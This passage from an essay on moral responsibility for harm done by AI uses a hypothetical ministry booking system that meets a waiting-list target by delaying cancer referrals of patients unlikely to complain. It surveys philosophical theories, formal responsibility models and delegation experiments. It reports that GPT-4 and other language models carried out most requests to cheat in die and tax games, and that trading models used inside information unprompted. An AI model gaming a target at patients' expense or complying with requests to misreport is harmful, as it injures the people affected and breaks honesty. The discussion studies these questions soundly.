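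Blaming the booking system would achieve little, because the ministry can retrain it or switch it off without deciding whether it was at fault. Blame might satisfy the public, but it would be directed at the wrong target. In a 2006 experiment that Danaher describes, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. He warns that manufacturers could exploit such quirks by designing robots that attract blame the manufacturers deserve. A ministry might likewise give its booking system a name and a friendly face to deflect blame from itself.

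If an AI booking system did one day meet all the conditions for blame, the ministry that ran it would have a different problem, because the system would have claims of its own against the ministry. Sparrow observes that if we could justly punish a robot soldier, we should also mourn its death.

### Gaps that may be acceptable

Perhaps some gaps in responsibility are acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare autonomous machines with bridges. We accept that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller argue that we should accept failures of machines too, provided that the machines reduce the overall risk, keep the risk to each person low and fail as rarely as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable but think the comparison assumes what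 it needs to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. The condition about each person's risk also matters in the waiting-list case, because the system put nearly all the risk on patients who seldom complain.

In a 2022 article, Danaher went further and argued that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that someone will have a serious complaint whatever a person decides, and the decision can leave lasting guilt. Leaving such a choice to a machine can spare people that burden. Suppose two patients are equally ill and only one can have this week's appointment. A doctor who faces this choice every week might reasonably prefer to leave it to software.

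This is a humane argument, and it could justify using a machine to choose between patients with equal claims. It does not help the ministry defend the delays, since nobody had to choose between holding back referrals and something just as bad. Officials may also call a choice tragic to avoid defending it. A government that wants to spare its doctors the choice should at least decide the criteria in public, and somebody would still have to answer for those criteria.

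### The state as the one to blame

If no person is to blame, an organisation might be. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can form its own judgements and act on them, and that these judgements may differ from those of its members. A committee can even reach a decision that all its members opposed. The group can therefore be responsible for something when no member is.

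Pettit's best-known example is a car ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, an inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts did not find any individual seriously enough at fault. Pettit thinks the company itself should bear the remaining responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that the same disaster left no gap. A crewman slept while the doors stood open, somebody failed to check them, and the designers made mistakes, so several people were responsible and the only difficulty is saying how much. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the crewman can be to blame for sleeping and the company for running its ships so that one sleeping crewman could sink them.

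On Pettit's account, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the ability to judge the options and access to the evidence, and has the control to act on its judgement. A state can meet all three conditions. Suppose the national statistics office noticed that hospitals were finding more cancers late, and the health ministry noticed that referrals had fallen in some districts. Each change was too small to worry the people who saw it, but anyone who had seen both would have suspected a problem. The state had the evidence, although no single official did. It could have stopped the system, but it failed to because its offices did not share what they knew.

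If a particular official had the job of connecting these figures, then an individual is at fault after all. But it may have been nobody's job, because a dozen governments had reorganised the offices over forty years and none had any special reason to think of it. In that case, it makes sense to say that the state was badly organised and that no person is to blame for more than a small part of that.

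If even the combined figures would have shown nothing unusual, the state could not have known either, and it has the same excuse as the minister. Group responsibility therefore covers harm that better organisation would have prevented, but still leaves no one to answer for harm that no organisation could have detected.

The delays are still the state's act. A booking clerk's actions on duty count as the ministry's even if the minister never hears of them, and the same should hold for software that does the clerk's work. Otherwise a government could avoid responsibility for its work by automating it. Huseby's point that the method went beyond what voters approved is a defense for the voters but not for the state, which chose and ran the system.

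This view is hard to combine with Sparrow's, because a state cannot suffer any more than a booking system can. If only beings that suffer can be responsible, states and companies never are. If states can be responsible because they form judgements and control what they do, then suffering is not a requirement, and one of the main reasons for excluding advanced AI no longer holds. List drew a similar parallel between groups and AI in 2021. A defender of state responsibility could reply that a state, unlike the booking system, is made up of people who feel shame and can reform it. That is a real difference, but it makes the state's responsibility depend rather heavily on its members again.

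### How the cost reaches people who are not to blame

If the state compensates the patients, its citizens pay. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Citizens can still ask why they should pay, even though the sums may be small. If the 2,000 patients received an average of 100,000 euros each, the total would be 200 million euros, or 20 euros for each of the ten million people who voted.

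Avia Pasternak argues that citizens of a democracy owe a share of repairing the harm their state causes, even if they are not to blame for it, because they take part in the state. *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* describes democratic citizenship as a kind of massive collective action, in which people willingly organise their conduct around the state's authority and together produce its policies. Pasternak thinks most citizens of undemocratic states should not have to pay, because they do not participate in the full sense.

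This covers both yes and no voters but, like Jubb's account of participation, it has trouble with a secret method. Pasternak's view works better if the harm comes from running the policy at all, just as a factory's owners share its losses when a machine breaks.

Huseby proposes a fallback for harms that citizens neither authorised nor caused. Someone always bears the cost of a harm, so if the people to blame cannot or will not pay and nobody else does, the victims are in effect made liable. He would therefore look for people who can afford to pay, then ask whether making them pay gives anyone a reason to prevent the next harm, and whether the result is fair, so that, for example, poor people do not end up compensating rich ones. Citizens of the state that caused the harm usually come first, because the prospect of paying gives them a reason to keep watch on their government. If the victims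 are fellow citizens, he would start with the citizens who were not harmed.

Huseby accepts that this makes some people pay because of bad luck. He says that the victims have had worse luck, and that it makes sense to share the bad luck according to who can bear it.

The incentive is the weak point here. Twenty euros gives a voter almost no reason to study hospital software, and the system was built so that studying it would not have helped. Huseby says that where the incentive is weak or absent, liability should not stay with the citizens, and we should look for others who can pay. The obvious candidate is the developer, which knows most about such systems and could spend more on finding hidden methods. So a theory meant to explain why citizens should pay may imply, in this case, that a company should pay much of the cost. The prospect of a public scandal might give citizens and their representatives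 more reason to ask questions than the 20 euros does, which would be a reason to publish the cost prominently, whoever pays it.

### Answering without being at fault

Payment does not require anyone to explain the harm. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can owe an explanation for a harm without being at fault, if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it. His example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck and no fault of his own. It would be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to hear what happened, that he had taken care, and that he recognises his part in it. He owes them an explanation even if all he can truthfully say is that he did his best.

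This fits the careful minister very well, because she helped cause the delays and guarding against harm to patients was part of her job. The same is true of the developer and probably several others, so Kiener concludes that AI produces too much responsibility instead of too little. This creates a practical difficulty, because if forty people each owe 2,000 patients an answer, each may wait for someone else to begin.

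Kiener's earlier proposal, from 2022, could help here. He asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying that they do, just as they can give permission by saying so. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had suggested in 2015 that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Kiener rejects this and defends a more modest power to make oneself answerable after the event. This limit seems right, because a minister cannot make herself guilty by saying "blame me", just as an innocent man cannot make himself guilty by confessing. She can still say that she will answer for the harm, which gives patients someone they can question and who owes them a reply.

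A new minister could do this too, even if she was not in government when the system was launched. She would have to do more than accept "full responsibility" at a press conference. A fair test is whether patients know more after she steps forward than they did before.

It may also happen that no one volunteers to answer for the harm. Danaher considers a rule, modelled on the military, under which senior managers of a company that releases autonomous robots answer for whatever the robots do. Everyone would know the rule in advance, which makes it fairer and encourages caution. A government could make the same rule for ministers who deploy AI. The rule could reasonably require them to explain what happened and, where necessary, resign, but it would be unreasonable to imprison a minister for something that no competent person could have prevented.

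Buddeberg draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that everyone shares a responsibility to notice problems, discuss them and make sure someone is assigned to deal with them. On this view, the public's role is to insist that a named person has that job before the system starts. Voters could reasonably do this in a referendum campaign, since doing so requires no knowledge of software.

### What the patients still lack

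Suppose the state pays each patient generously, and an inquiry finds that no person was to blame. Some patients will still want more, and not only revenge. Sparrow says the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and what that person's reasons were. Similarly, a woman whose cancer spread while her referral sat in a queue will want to know why hers was among the referrals delayed, and compensation does not give her that explanation.

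The true answer is that the system predicted she would not complain. If an official had reasoned that way, she could have confronted him, and he might have been ashamed. Here no person had that reason, though it determined what happened to her. Buddeberg points out that when no one understands how a system reached a result, a human supervisor cannot justify the result and can at best explain why or how people used the system. In this case the records may show how the system chose, but that would explain the choice without justifying it.

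*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a society can respect victims without punishing anyone. Punishment is one way to acknowledge publicly that what happened to a victim was wrong, but there are others, such as the chapter's example of a funeral. For the patients, a formal apology in parliament might do something similar, especially if it admitted that the state had treated their patience as a reason to neglect them.

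This will not satisfy everybody. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were unhappy with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished. They may well have had a point, since some individuals' conduct deserved a closer look. The same suspicion is healthy here, because a finding that nobody was to blame suits everyone who might have been blamed. Patients have good reason to reject such a finding unless people independent of the ministry and the developer have looked for a culprit and found none.

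## Whether a chain of votes and delegations can clear every individual

An inquiry may find nobody to blame because it missed a culprit or because the procedure left nobody responsible. Computer scientists and economists have studied the second possibility with simple models in which people or machines make choices, in turn or all at once, that lead to a result. The answers are exact, but they depend heavily on the definition of responsibility, and two leading definitions give different results even for a vote of two against one.

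### One voter's share

Suppose eleven people vote and a candidate wins 6–5. Any of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching sides. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single switch would have changed the result, but it would be strange to conclude that no vote helped cause the victory. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore measure a supporter's responsibility by k, the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that supporter's vote decided the result. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Each supporter has degree 1 at 6–5, where k is 0, and degree 1/6 at 11–0, where five others would have to switch first. People who voted against the winner have degree 0.

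In the waiting-list referendum, 5.4 million of the ten million voters said yes. If a tie counts as a defeat, the target needed 5,000,001 votes, so 399,999 other yes voters would have had to switch before any one yes vote became decisive. Each yes voter therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/400,000 for the target. If the delays would not have happened without the target, each yes voter has the same degree for the delays. The minister could have prevented the delays on her own by refusing to launch the system, so her degree is 1.

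These figures are not shares of a fixed total. The yes voters' degrees add up to 13.5, not counting the minister's. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities, and calls the formula naive. One alternative it suggests is 1/2ᵏ, which would give each yes voter a degree with about 120,000 zeros after the decimal point. The facts of the referendum do not determine which formula to use.

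The answer also depends on how the vote is modeled. Chockler and Halpern note that if a model of the 11–0 election treats ten of the voters as a single unit, the eleventh voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2 instead of 1/6, because only one thing has to change before her vote is decisive. Grouping voters the same way in the referendum would raise a yes voter's degree from 1/400,000 to 1/2. Giving the ten-voter unit more weight than a single voter solves the problem here, but someone has to choose the weights.

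Even if everyone agreed on the formula, a small degree of responsibility would not show that a voter deserves little blame. Under the formula, each supporter's degree shrinks as the majority grows. If a referendum on ethnic cleansing passed by four million votes instead of one million, each supporter's degree would be smaller, but she would have no less to be ashamed of. Otherwise she could reduce her own blame by persuading her neighbours to vote the same way. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure. They also mention a principle of American injury law, that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Suzy and Billy each have degree 1/2 if their rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, but the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy is broke.

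Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what she believes before she acts. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none knows which. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. A yes voter who thought there was a 1% chance of such delays, and guessed the margin correctly, would have a degree of blame of one in 40 million. If she never considered the possibility, her degree of blame would be zero.

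This brings foreseeability into the calculation but doesn't settle what people ought to foresee. A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing about its side effects has a degree of blame of 0 if we go by what he believed. If the side effects were well documented and we go by what he should have known, his degree of blame is high. The definition works with either set of beliefs, so people still have to argue about which to use. It also deliberately leaves out intentions, so a voter who hoped for the delays would be no more to blame under it than one who would have hated them.

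The yes voters have a good excuse, because they could not have foreseen the scheme. That excuse would be just as good if the referendum had passed by a single vote.

### Who could have guaranteed a different result

Under Naumov and Tao's definition, an agent is responsible for a result if they could at some point have guaranteed the other result, whatever everyone else did. How close the vote was doesn't matter. Their example is the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles, which the president must authorise before two officers turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. But if the country is under attack and the president does not order a counter-strike, there is a responsibility gap, because nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate. The president could not guarantee that both officers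 would turn their keys, and neither officer could launch anything alone.

Naumov and Tao's main theorem covers procedures with two possible results in which everyone knows all the earlier choices. Such a procedure has no responsibility gaps exactly when every path through it reaches a point where one agent can secure either result. They call this an elected dictatorship, because the earlier choices in effect pick the agent who will decide.

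An elected dictatorship has no gaps because someone who could have secured either result could have secured the one that didn't happen, and so is responsible for the one that did. Conversely, a procedure without gaps must be an elected dictatorship. Suppose that, at the earliest point on a path through the procedure where anybody can guarantee a result, Carol can guarantee a yes. Nobody else can guarantee a no at that point, because the two guarantees would conflict. If Carol can't guarantee a no either, she can keep making choices that preserve her guarantee of a yes, and the others can always respond in a way that doesn't let her secure a no. The procedure could then end in a yes that no individual had ever been able to prevent. That would be a gap, so Carol must have been able to secure either result.

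In one example, a university dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member is ever responsible, because none of them can guarantee either result. The dean is responsible whatever the committee does, because she could have decided the question herself. Under this definition, officials remain responsible for a decision they delegate if they were free to make it themselves.

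The theorem requires someone to be responsible for good results as well as bad ones, which is more than the hospital patients need. It also fails when there are three possible results. In Naumov and Tao's example, one agent can block any particular result, so somebody is always responsible, even though nobody can guarantee one.

When people lack full information, a strategy counts only if the agent knew it would work. A procedure still has no gaps if every path includes someone who knows how to secure either result, but some procedures have no gaps even without such a person. Every gap-free procedure does have someone on each path who knows how to secure one result and has some way of securing the other, perhaps without knowing what that way is.

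A variation on the example of Bob and the straws shows that this weaker condition does not always prevent a gap. Bob and Alice have tied in an election and will draw straws for the seat, as two candidates for Northumberland County Council did in 2017, but Bob may also give up the seat without drawing. He therefore knows a sure way to lose. He could win by pulling the right straw, but he can't tell which one it is. If he draws and loses, nobody is responsible for his defeat.

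### The waiting-list case in miniature

The following much simplified example applies Naumov and Tao's definition to hospital waiting lists, which they do not discuss. Three people vote at the same time on the target. If at least two vote yes, the minister can either refuse to use the AI system or deploy it. If she deploys it, the system picks a harmful or a harmless method. There is no harm if the vote fails or the minister refuses.

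Suppose the vote passes, the minister deploys the system, and it picks the harmful method. No voter is responsible, because the other two could have passed the target without her. The minister is responsible, because she could have refused to deploy the system. The AI system is also responsible, because it could have picked the harmless method. These conclusions would be the same with three million voters instead of three. The AI system is the "elected dictator" on this path, because once the minister deploys it, it alone can secure either result.

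If the law takes away the minister's power to refuse, she is no longer responsible, and only the AI system is left. This leaves a responsibility gap if the system is not a moral agent. In the model, the system counts as responsible merely because it had a harmless option, which does not show that it can deserve blame. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suggest in a footnote that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. This would fill the gap by assumption, and the ministry and the developer would still disagree about how to divide the responsibility.

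If the minister can refuse, her ignorance of the system's methods does not clear her, because she knew that refusing would prevent any harm the system might do. This reasoning resembles tracing her blame back to the launch, but it is much cruder, because it holds her responsible however carefully she tested the system. But if the law forces her to choose between two systems, one of them harmful, and she cannot tell which, she is like Bob with his two straws, and no human being is responsible.

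Whoever took away the minister's power to refuse may bear some responsibility. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines second-order responsibility as "the responsibility for the fact that no one is accountable". An academic who fails to review a paper assigned to him is responsible for the missing review. If the conference chair assigned the paper to nobody, no reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for there being no reviewer to hold to account. An official who alone drafted the law on the AI system could be in the chair's position. If the official had left the minister's power to refuse in the law, patients could still have been harmed, but the minister would have been responsible.

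Jiang and Naumov prove that if several agents each act once, one after another, and something goes wrong, at least one of them is responsible at some order. With three agents, one must be responsible for the harm, for the lack of anyone responsible for the harm, or for the lack of anyone responsible for that lack. A chain of delegations therefore seems unable to clear every agent, though the responsible agent may be a machine. The result also does not cover secret ballots, in which people act at the same time. If the referendum itself had abolished the minister's power, for example, no single voter could have prevented this.

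### Influence that falls short of a guarantee

Suppose two of the three people voted yes and one voted no. Chockler and Halpern give each yes voter a degree of responsibility of 1, whereas Naumov and Tao hold that neither yes voter is responsible.

| | Degree of responsibility for the harm | Could have guaranteed no harm | Could have guaranteed no harm if the minister cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
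| Each yes voter | 1 | No | No |
| Minister | 1 | Yes | No |
| AI system | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The two definitions give different answers because Chockler and Halpern keep the other votes as cast and ask what would have happened if one vote had been different. Either yes voter could have defeated the target by switching. Naumov and Tao ask what a voter could have ensured when she voted, without knowing how the others would vote. If the three had voted openly in turn and the first two had split, the last voter could have ensured that the target failed, and she would be responsible under both definitions.

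Both definitions are obviously flawed as guides to blame, because the first makes a voter's responsibility depend on how strangers voted and the second clears people who have plainly done wrong. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe three people who vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all vote to kill it. None could have guaranteed that the cat would live, but most people would say all three are responsible.

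One remedy is a "best-effort" definition, under which people are responsible if harm occurs and they did not do what they could to prevent it. This makes all three responsible for the cat's death. But the yes voters would also be responsible for the delays, since a no vote could only have made the delays less likely. By the same reasoning, someone who voted to build a hospital would be responsible if a surgeon there later made a mistake. The definition leaves out the good a voter hoped to do and what she could foresee, whereas the people who voted to kill the cat knew exactly what they were choosing.

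Requiring a guarantee also misses most negligence, because negligence usually means failing to reduce a risk, and few negligent people could have removed the risk entirely. Suppose an inspector didn't bother to run a test that would have exposed the delayed referrals 99 times out of 100. He is not responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition, because the test might have missed them. By training the system differently, the developer could have made the harmful method much less likely, but probably not impossible. It would be responsible only because it could have refused to sell the system, which is equally true of the most careful developer.

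So a gap in one of these models does not prove that nobody is to blame. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) makes a related argument that Thompson and Pettit conclude too quickly that individual responsibility falls short. Thompson was writing about the problem of many hands, and Pettit about groups that are responsible when no member is.

### The price of closing gaps

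Some responsibility gaps disappear when people act in turn and know what the others have done. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team, Ann, Bob and Charles, who must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony or be disqualified. If they dress without consulting one another and Ann matches neither man, no one is responsible, since none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann dresses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

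Even when people decide one after another, the procedure can leave nobody responsible for the outcome. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose the board decides first and refuses, and the prisoner turns out to be innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused too, and the governor had no power to overrule the board. Nobody is therefore responsible for the execution. The same would be true if the governor decided first and refused. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking whether a procedure can leave nobody responsible is computationally hard in general, even if everyone acts only once and in a fixed order.

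The minister's power to refuse has a similar drawback. It makes her responsible if the system hurts people. But if she turns down a good system and patients get sicker while they wait, she is not responsible on this definition, because she could not have guaranteed that the system would help them. If the only reform were to give more officials a veto, more people would be responsible when a system they allowed caused harm, but still nobody would be responsible for the harm of doing nothing.

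Vetoes also make it more likely that several people are responsible for the same result. Computer scientists call this diffusion of responsibility, though in ordinary use the phrase suggests that each person bears only a little. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures in which agents act in turn and know every earlier choice. They prove that only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion, which with two agents means that one of them must be able to secure any result from the start.

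Naumov and Tao's main example of diffusion of responsibility is the American system of checks and balances. If Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because either could have made it law. Naumov and Tao think diffusion is usually undesirable because it lets people blame one another in a circle. A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion, but only because no individual voter is responsible.

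Mohsen and Naumov treat overlapping responsibility as a safeguard. In their terms, a procedure ensures k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for each harmful result. In their example, there are three lakes and six factories. The factories act in turn, and each must dump one load of waste into one of the two lakes it can reach. Four loads in the same lake kill the fish. If one AI agent controls all six factories, it alone is responsible for any deaths. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either can keep the fish alive by putting one load in each lake, since the other can then add at most two to any lake. So if fish die, both agents are responsible. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if k-oversight can be achieved by changing who controls which decision, k agents are enough, and give an efficient method for finding such an arrangement.

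Giving several people the power to stop a harm spreads responsibility among them, but that seems a small drawback given the protection it provides. It may be hard to decide whom to punish most, but each of them could have stopped the harm alone, so none can plead that their part was too small to matter. In the miniature waiting-list case, an independent inspector with the power to cancel the launch would give the patients a second person to hold responsible. A second AI system in this role might make the harm less likely, but it would not give the patients another person to hold responsible.

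Ruling out responsibility gaps has another drawback. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees show that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out gaps only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the result. Their definition of responsibility is less demanding and depends on whether people took the most effective action against the result. The procedures they study include committees that judge an option by several criteria.

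Suppose a committee of three must approve the booking system if a majority finds it safe, a majority finds it lawful and a majority finds it affordable. One member doubts only its safety, another only its legality and the third only its cost. The system passes each test by two votes to one, so the committee approves a system that every member thinks it should reject. Pettit and others see a gap here, because no individual seems responsible for the decision. Braham and van Hees replied in 2011 that there is no gap if members may vote untruthfully. The member who doubted only the system's safety could also have voted that it was unlawful, and it would have failed that test. *The Problem of No Hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2022) works out exactly when such committees have gaps. But letting officials escape responsibility only by misreporting their views would be a poor way to make a ministry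 more accountable.

Holding each member responsible only for the findings she voted for seems fairer, but it fragments responsibility. If a patient asked why the committee approved the system, two members would explain why it was safe, two why it was lawful and two why it was affordable, but none would defend the decision to buy it.

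## What experiments show about delegation and blame

A minister who expects people to blame the software has less reason to care how it reaches her target. Some experiments have tested whether people ask for worse conduct when they hand a task to a machine. Others have measured whom people punish when a delegated choice or a group vote hurts them.

### Setting a goal instead of giving orders

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on handing tasks to machines. In the main game, each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported them, and earned one US cent for every point reported. Everybody saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

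Study 1 randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, while the other three had to let a simple program report them, with each group instructing it in a different way. Study 2 let its 801 participants refuse the program, and about half did, regardless of how they would have had to instruct it. Honesty rates were almost the same in both studies.

| Who or what reported | What participants did | Honest participants |
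|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Said what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of examples: honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

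Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as cheats or be seen that way. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the same false reports as someone who writes a rule to report a two as a six, but without having to ask for them. This doesn't explain everything, because honesty also fell by about 20 points among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

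The 15 per cent figure probably makes the dial look worse than it is. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so about 14 per cent of people would have been counted as honest if they had all turned it at random. But the main results also hold when the researchers measure how far the reports exceeded the real rolls. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest dial users cheated as much as they could. That is at least a quarter of all dial users, compared with the roughly 14 per cent expected from random turning.

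The health ministry also set a goal and left the method open. But in the die game, lying about the rolls was the only way to raise profit, and anybody could see that. There were honest ways to pursue the ministry's target, such as opening evening clinics and hiring more surgeons. So the experiment is good evidence about a minister who suspects what her target will lead to and would rather not spell it out, but weak evidence about a yes voter who simply wanted patients to see specialists sooner.

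Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding ways of instructing machines that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do. A ministry could apply this by making officials write down which methods they would accept before they set a target. The list would never be complete, but an official would find it harder to approve "delay the patients who won't complain" than a numerical target.

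### Agents told to cheat

In Study 3 the researchers replaced the simple programs with language models, which take instructions in ordinary words. They asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine, and recruited another 975 people to act as the human agents, who earned a bonus for following the instructions. They found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. The dial's vagueness seems to have mattered more than whether the agent was a machine.

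Study 4 repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which people earned money and declared it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. This time people did want slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended machine agents to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent.

The press release reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, carried out 93 per cent of requests for full cheating in the die game, while human agents carried out 42 per cent. In the tax game the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. These figures overstate the humans' honesty, because people and the model were equally likely to declare all the income in the tax game after a request for full cheating. Each did so in 35 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, most people hid only part of the income, whereas the model usually hid all of it, so human agents seem to limit the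 damage more than they prevent it.

Three other models also mostly complied. Reminders about honesty helped, but only an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked well on all four models in the die game. A general reminder about fairness would be much easier to apply across a whole government, but it was much less effective.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The compliance rates are therefore a poor guide to how the models a ministry could buy at the end of 2026 would behave, though the findings about people are likely to hold for longer.

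Nobody told the booking system to cheat. Köbis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment closer to the waiting-list case, in which language models trading for profit used inside information without being told to, much like Huseby's investor. In their own supplementary study, people who chose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A ministry that bought whichever product had shrunk other countries' lists fastest could also choose a dishonest system, without meaning to.

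### Punishing the person who hands over the choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could give everyone five points, or give nine each to A and B and one each to the two receivers. A could also hand the choice to B, who had to accept it. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

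When A chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose it, they took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. A's share of the punishment fell even though A could have chosen the fair split and had gained just as much from the unfair one.

The A players seem to have expected that delegating would reduce their punishment. When receivers could not punish anyone, 17 per cent of A players delegated, compared with 56 per cent when receivers could punish. Delegating also earned A players the most on average, since enough B players made the unfair choice and took the punishment for it. In a ten-round version, receivers never learned to punish delegators more, and the share of A players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

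Player B is more like a contractor than a piece of software, because B had a free choice and could lose money. In another version, A could leave the decision to a computerised die that had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. Receivers took 4.64 points from an A player who chose the unfair split directly, and 2.98 from one who left it to the die and got the unfair result. Receivers shifted hardly any of the difference to B, so the total that A and B lost fell from about 5.0 points to 3.7. This looks like a responsibility gap on a very small scale. It may be a reasonable one, because taking a 40 per cent risk of hurting somebody is less bad than hurting them for certain.

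An AI system falls somewhere between player B and the die. Like B, it can pick a method because of what the method will achieve, but taking points from it would be useless. The minister will escape most of the punishment if the public treats the booking system like B, but she will still receive well over half of it if the public treats the system like a die.

The punishment also depended on luck. Players in role A who used the die lost 2.98 points if it came up unfair and 0.56 if it came up fair, although they had done the same thing. Few philosophers would say that luck can make a person five times as blameworthy, though some think it can affect how much blame a person deserves. The points receivers take away in these games measure how people react when they have just lost money, so they can't establish who was at fault.

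### Who takes the blame for a vote

Several experimenters have extended this kind of game to group decisions. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) divided 144 people into groups of six. Three members of each group voted openly, one after another, to give either five points to everyone or nine to each voter and one to each of the other three, the receivers. A receiver could then punish any of the voters.

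When the unfair split won, receivers took an average of 2.12 points from the voter who had decided the result. They took 1.72 from a voter who had supported the split while the result was still open, and 0.86 from one who supported it after it had already won. Some voters tried to avoid casting the deciding vote. About a fifth of those who chose the unfair split when their vote decided the result voted against it when they could leave the decision to a later voter.

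The extra punishment for the deciding voter has not replicated consistently. In *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, Kraus (2026) ran a modified version with 270 people. Receivers gave the most punishment to the first person to vote for the unfair split, at 2.30 points, compared with 1.82 for the deciding voter. Kraus had changed several things at once. One of the two splits was preselected, some sessions gave the votes to people with better school grades, and receivers reacted to real votes over six rounds instead of saying beforehand how they would punish every possible sequence. The use of grades made no significant difference, but it is hard to tell which of the other changes did. Kraus also describes an experiment with larger groups in which the deciding voter was again punished most. Some participants in that experiment punished the deciding voter, others punished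 everyone who had voted for the unfair split, and a large share punished hardly anyone.

Real voters usually choose between options that somebody else has picked. To study this, Caputo and Duch (2024, *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*) let one voter, the proposer, decide which two of three splits would go to a vote. The splits gave each voter nine points and each receiver one, or seven and three, or five each. Some proposers left out the equal split and then voted for the seven-three split. They lost 1.29 points on average, while other voters who cast the same vote lost only 0.31. When the equal split was on the ballot, proposers fared about the same as other voters. Casting the deciding vote made no significant difference in any of these situations. The experiment had only 60 participants, although each played thirty rounds.

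In an earlier study by Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, group members voted at the same time, and some votes counted for more than others. Receivers mostly punished the proposer and the member with the largest vote, and paid little attention to who could have vetoed the result. This is almost the reverse of Naumov and Tao's definition, which holds people responsible for a harm because they had the power to block it.

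With 5.4 million secret yes votes, the patients in the waiting-list case could never identify a first or deciding voter, but they could easily find out who wrote the referendum question. The experiments with proposers therefore give some reason to expect the public to blame the question's drafters, which fits the earlier argument that a careless question is mainly their fault. But receivers in Caputo and Duch's game punished proposers for offering only unfair options, whereas the referendum let people keep things as they were, and its other option looked harmless.

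People also take someone's office into account. *Attribution of responsibility for corrupt decisions* (Montero, Possajennikov and Verbel, 2024) reports an experiment in which one participant proposed a bribe and another decided whether to accept it. Victims or bystanders then judged them both. They consistently held the participant labelled a public official more responsible than the one labelled a citizen, and this label mattered more than who had proposed the bribe. People would probably judge a minister more harshly than a voter too, although taking a bribe betrays an official's duty in a way that buying software does not.

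### Officials who follow an algorithm

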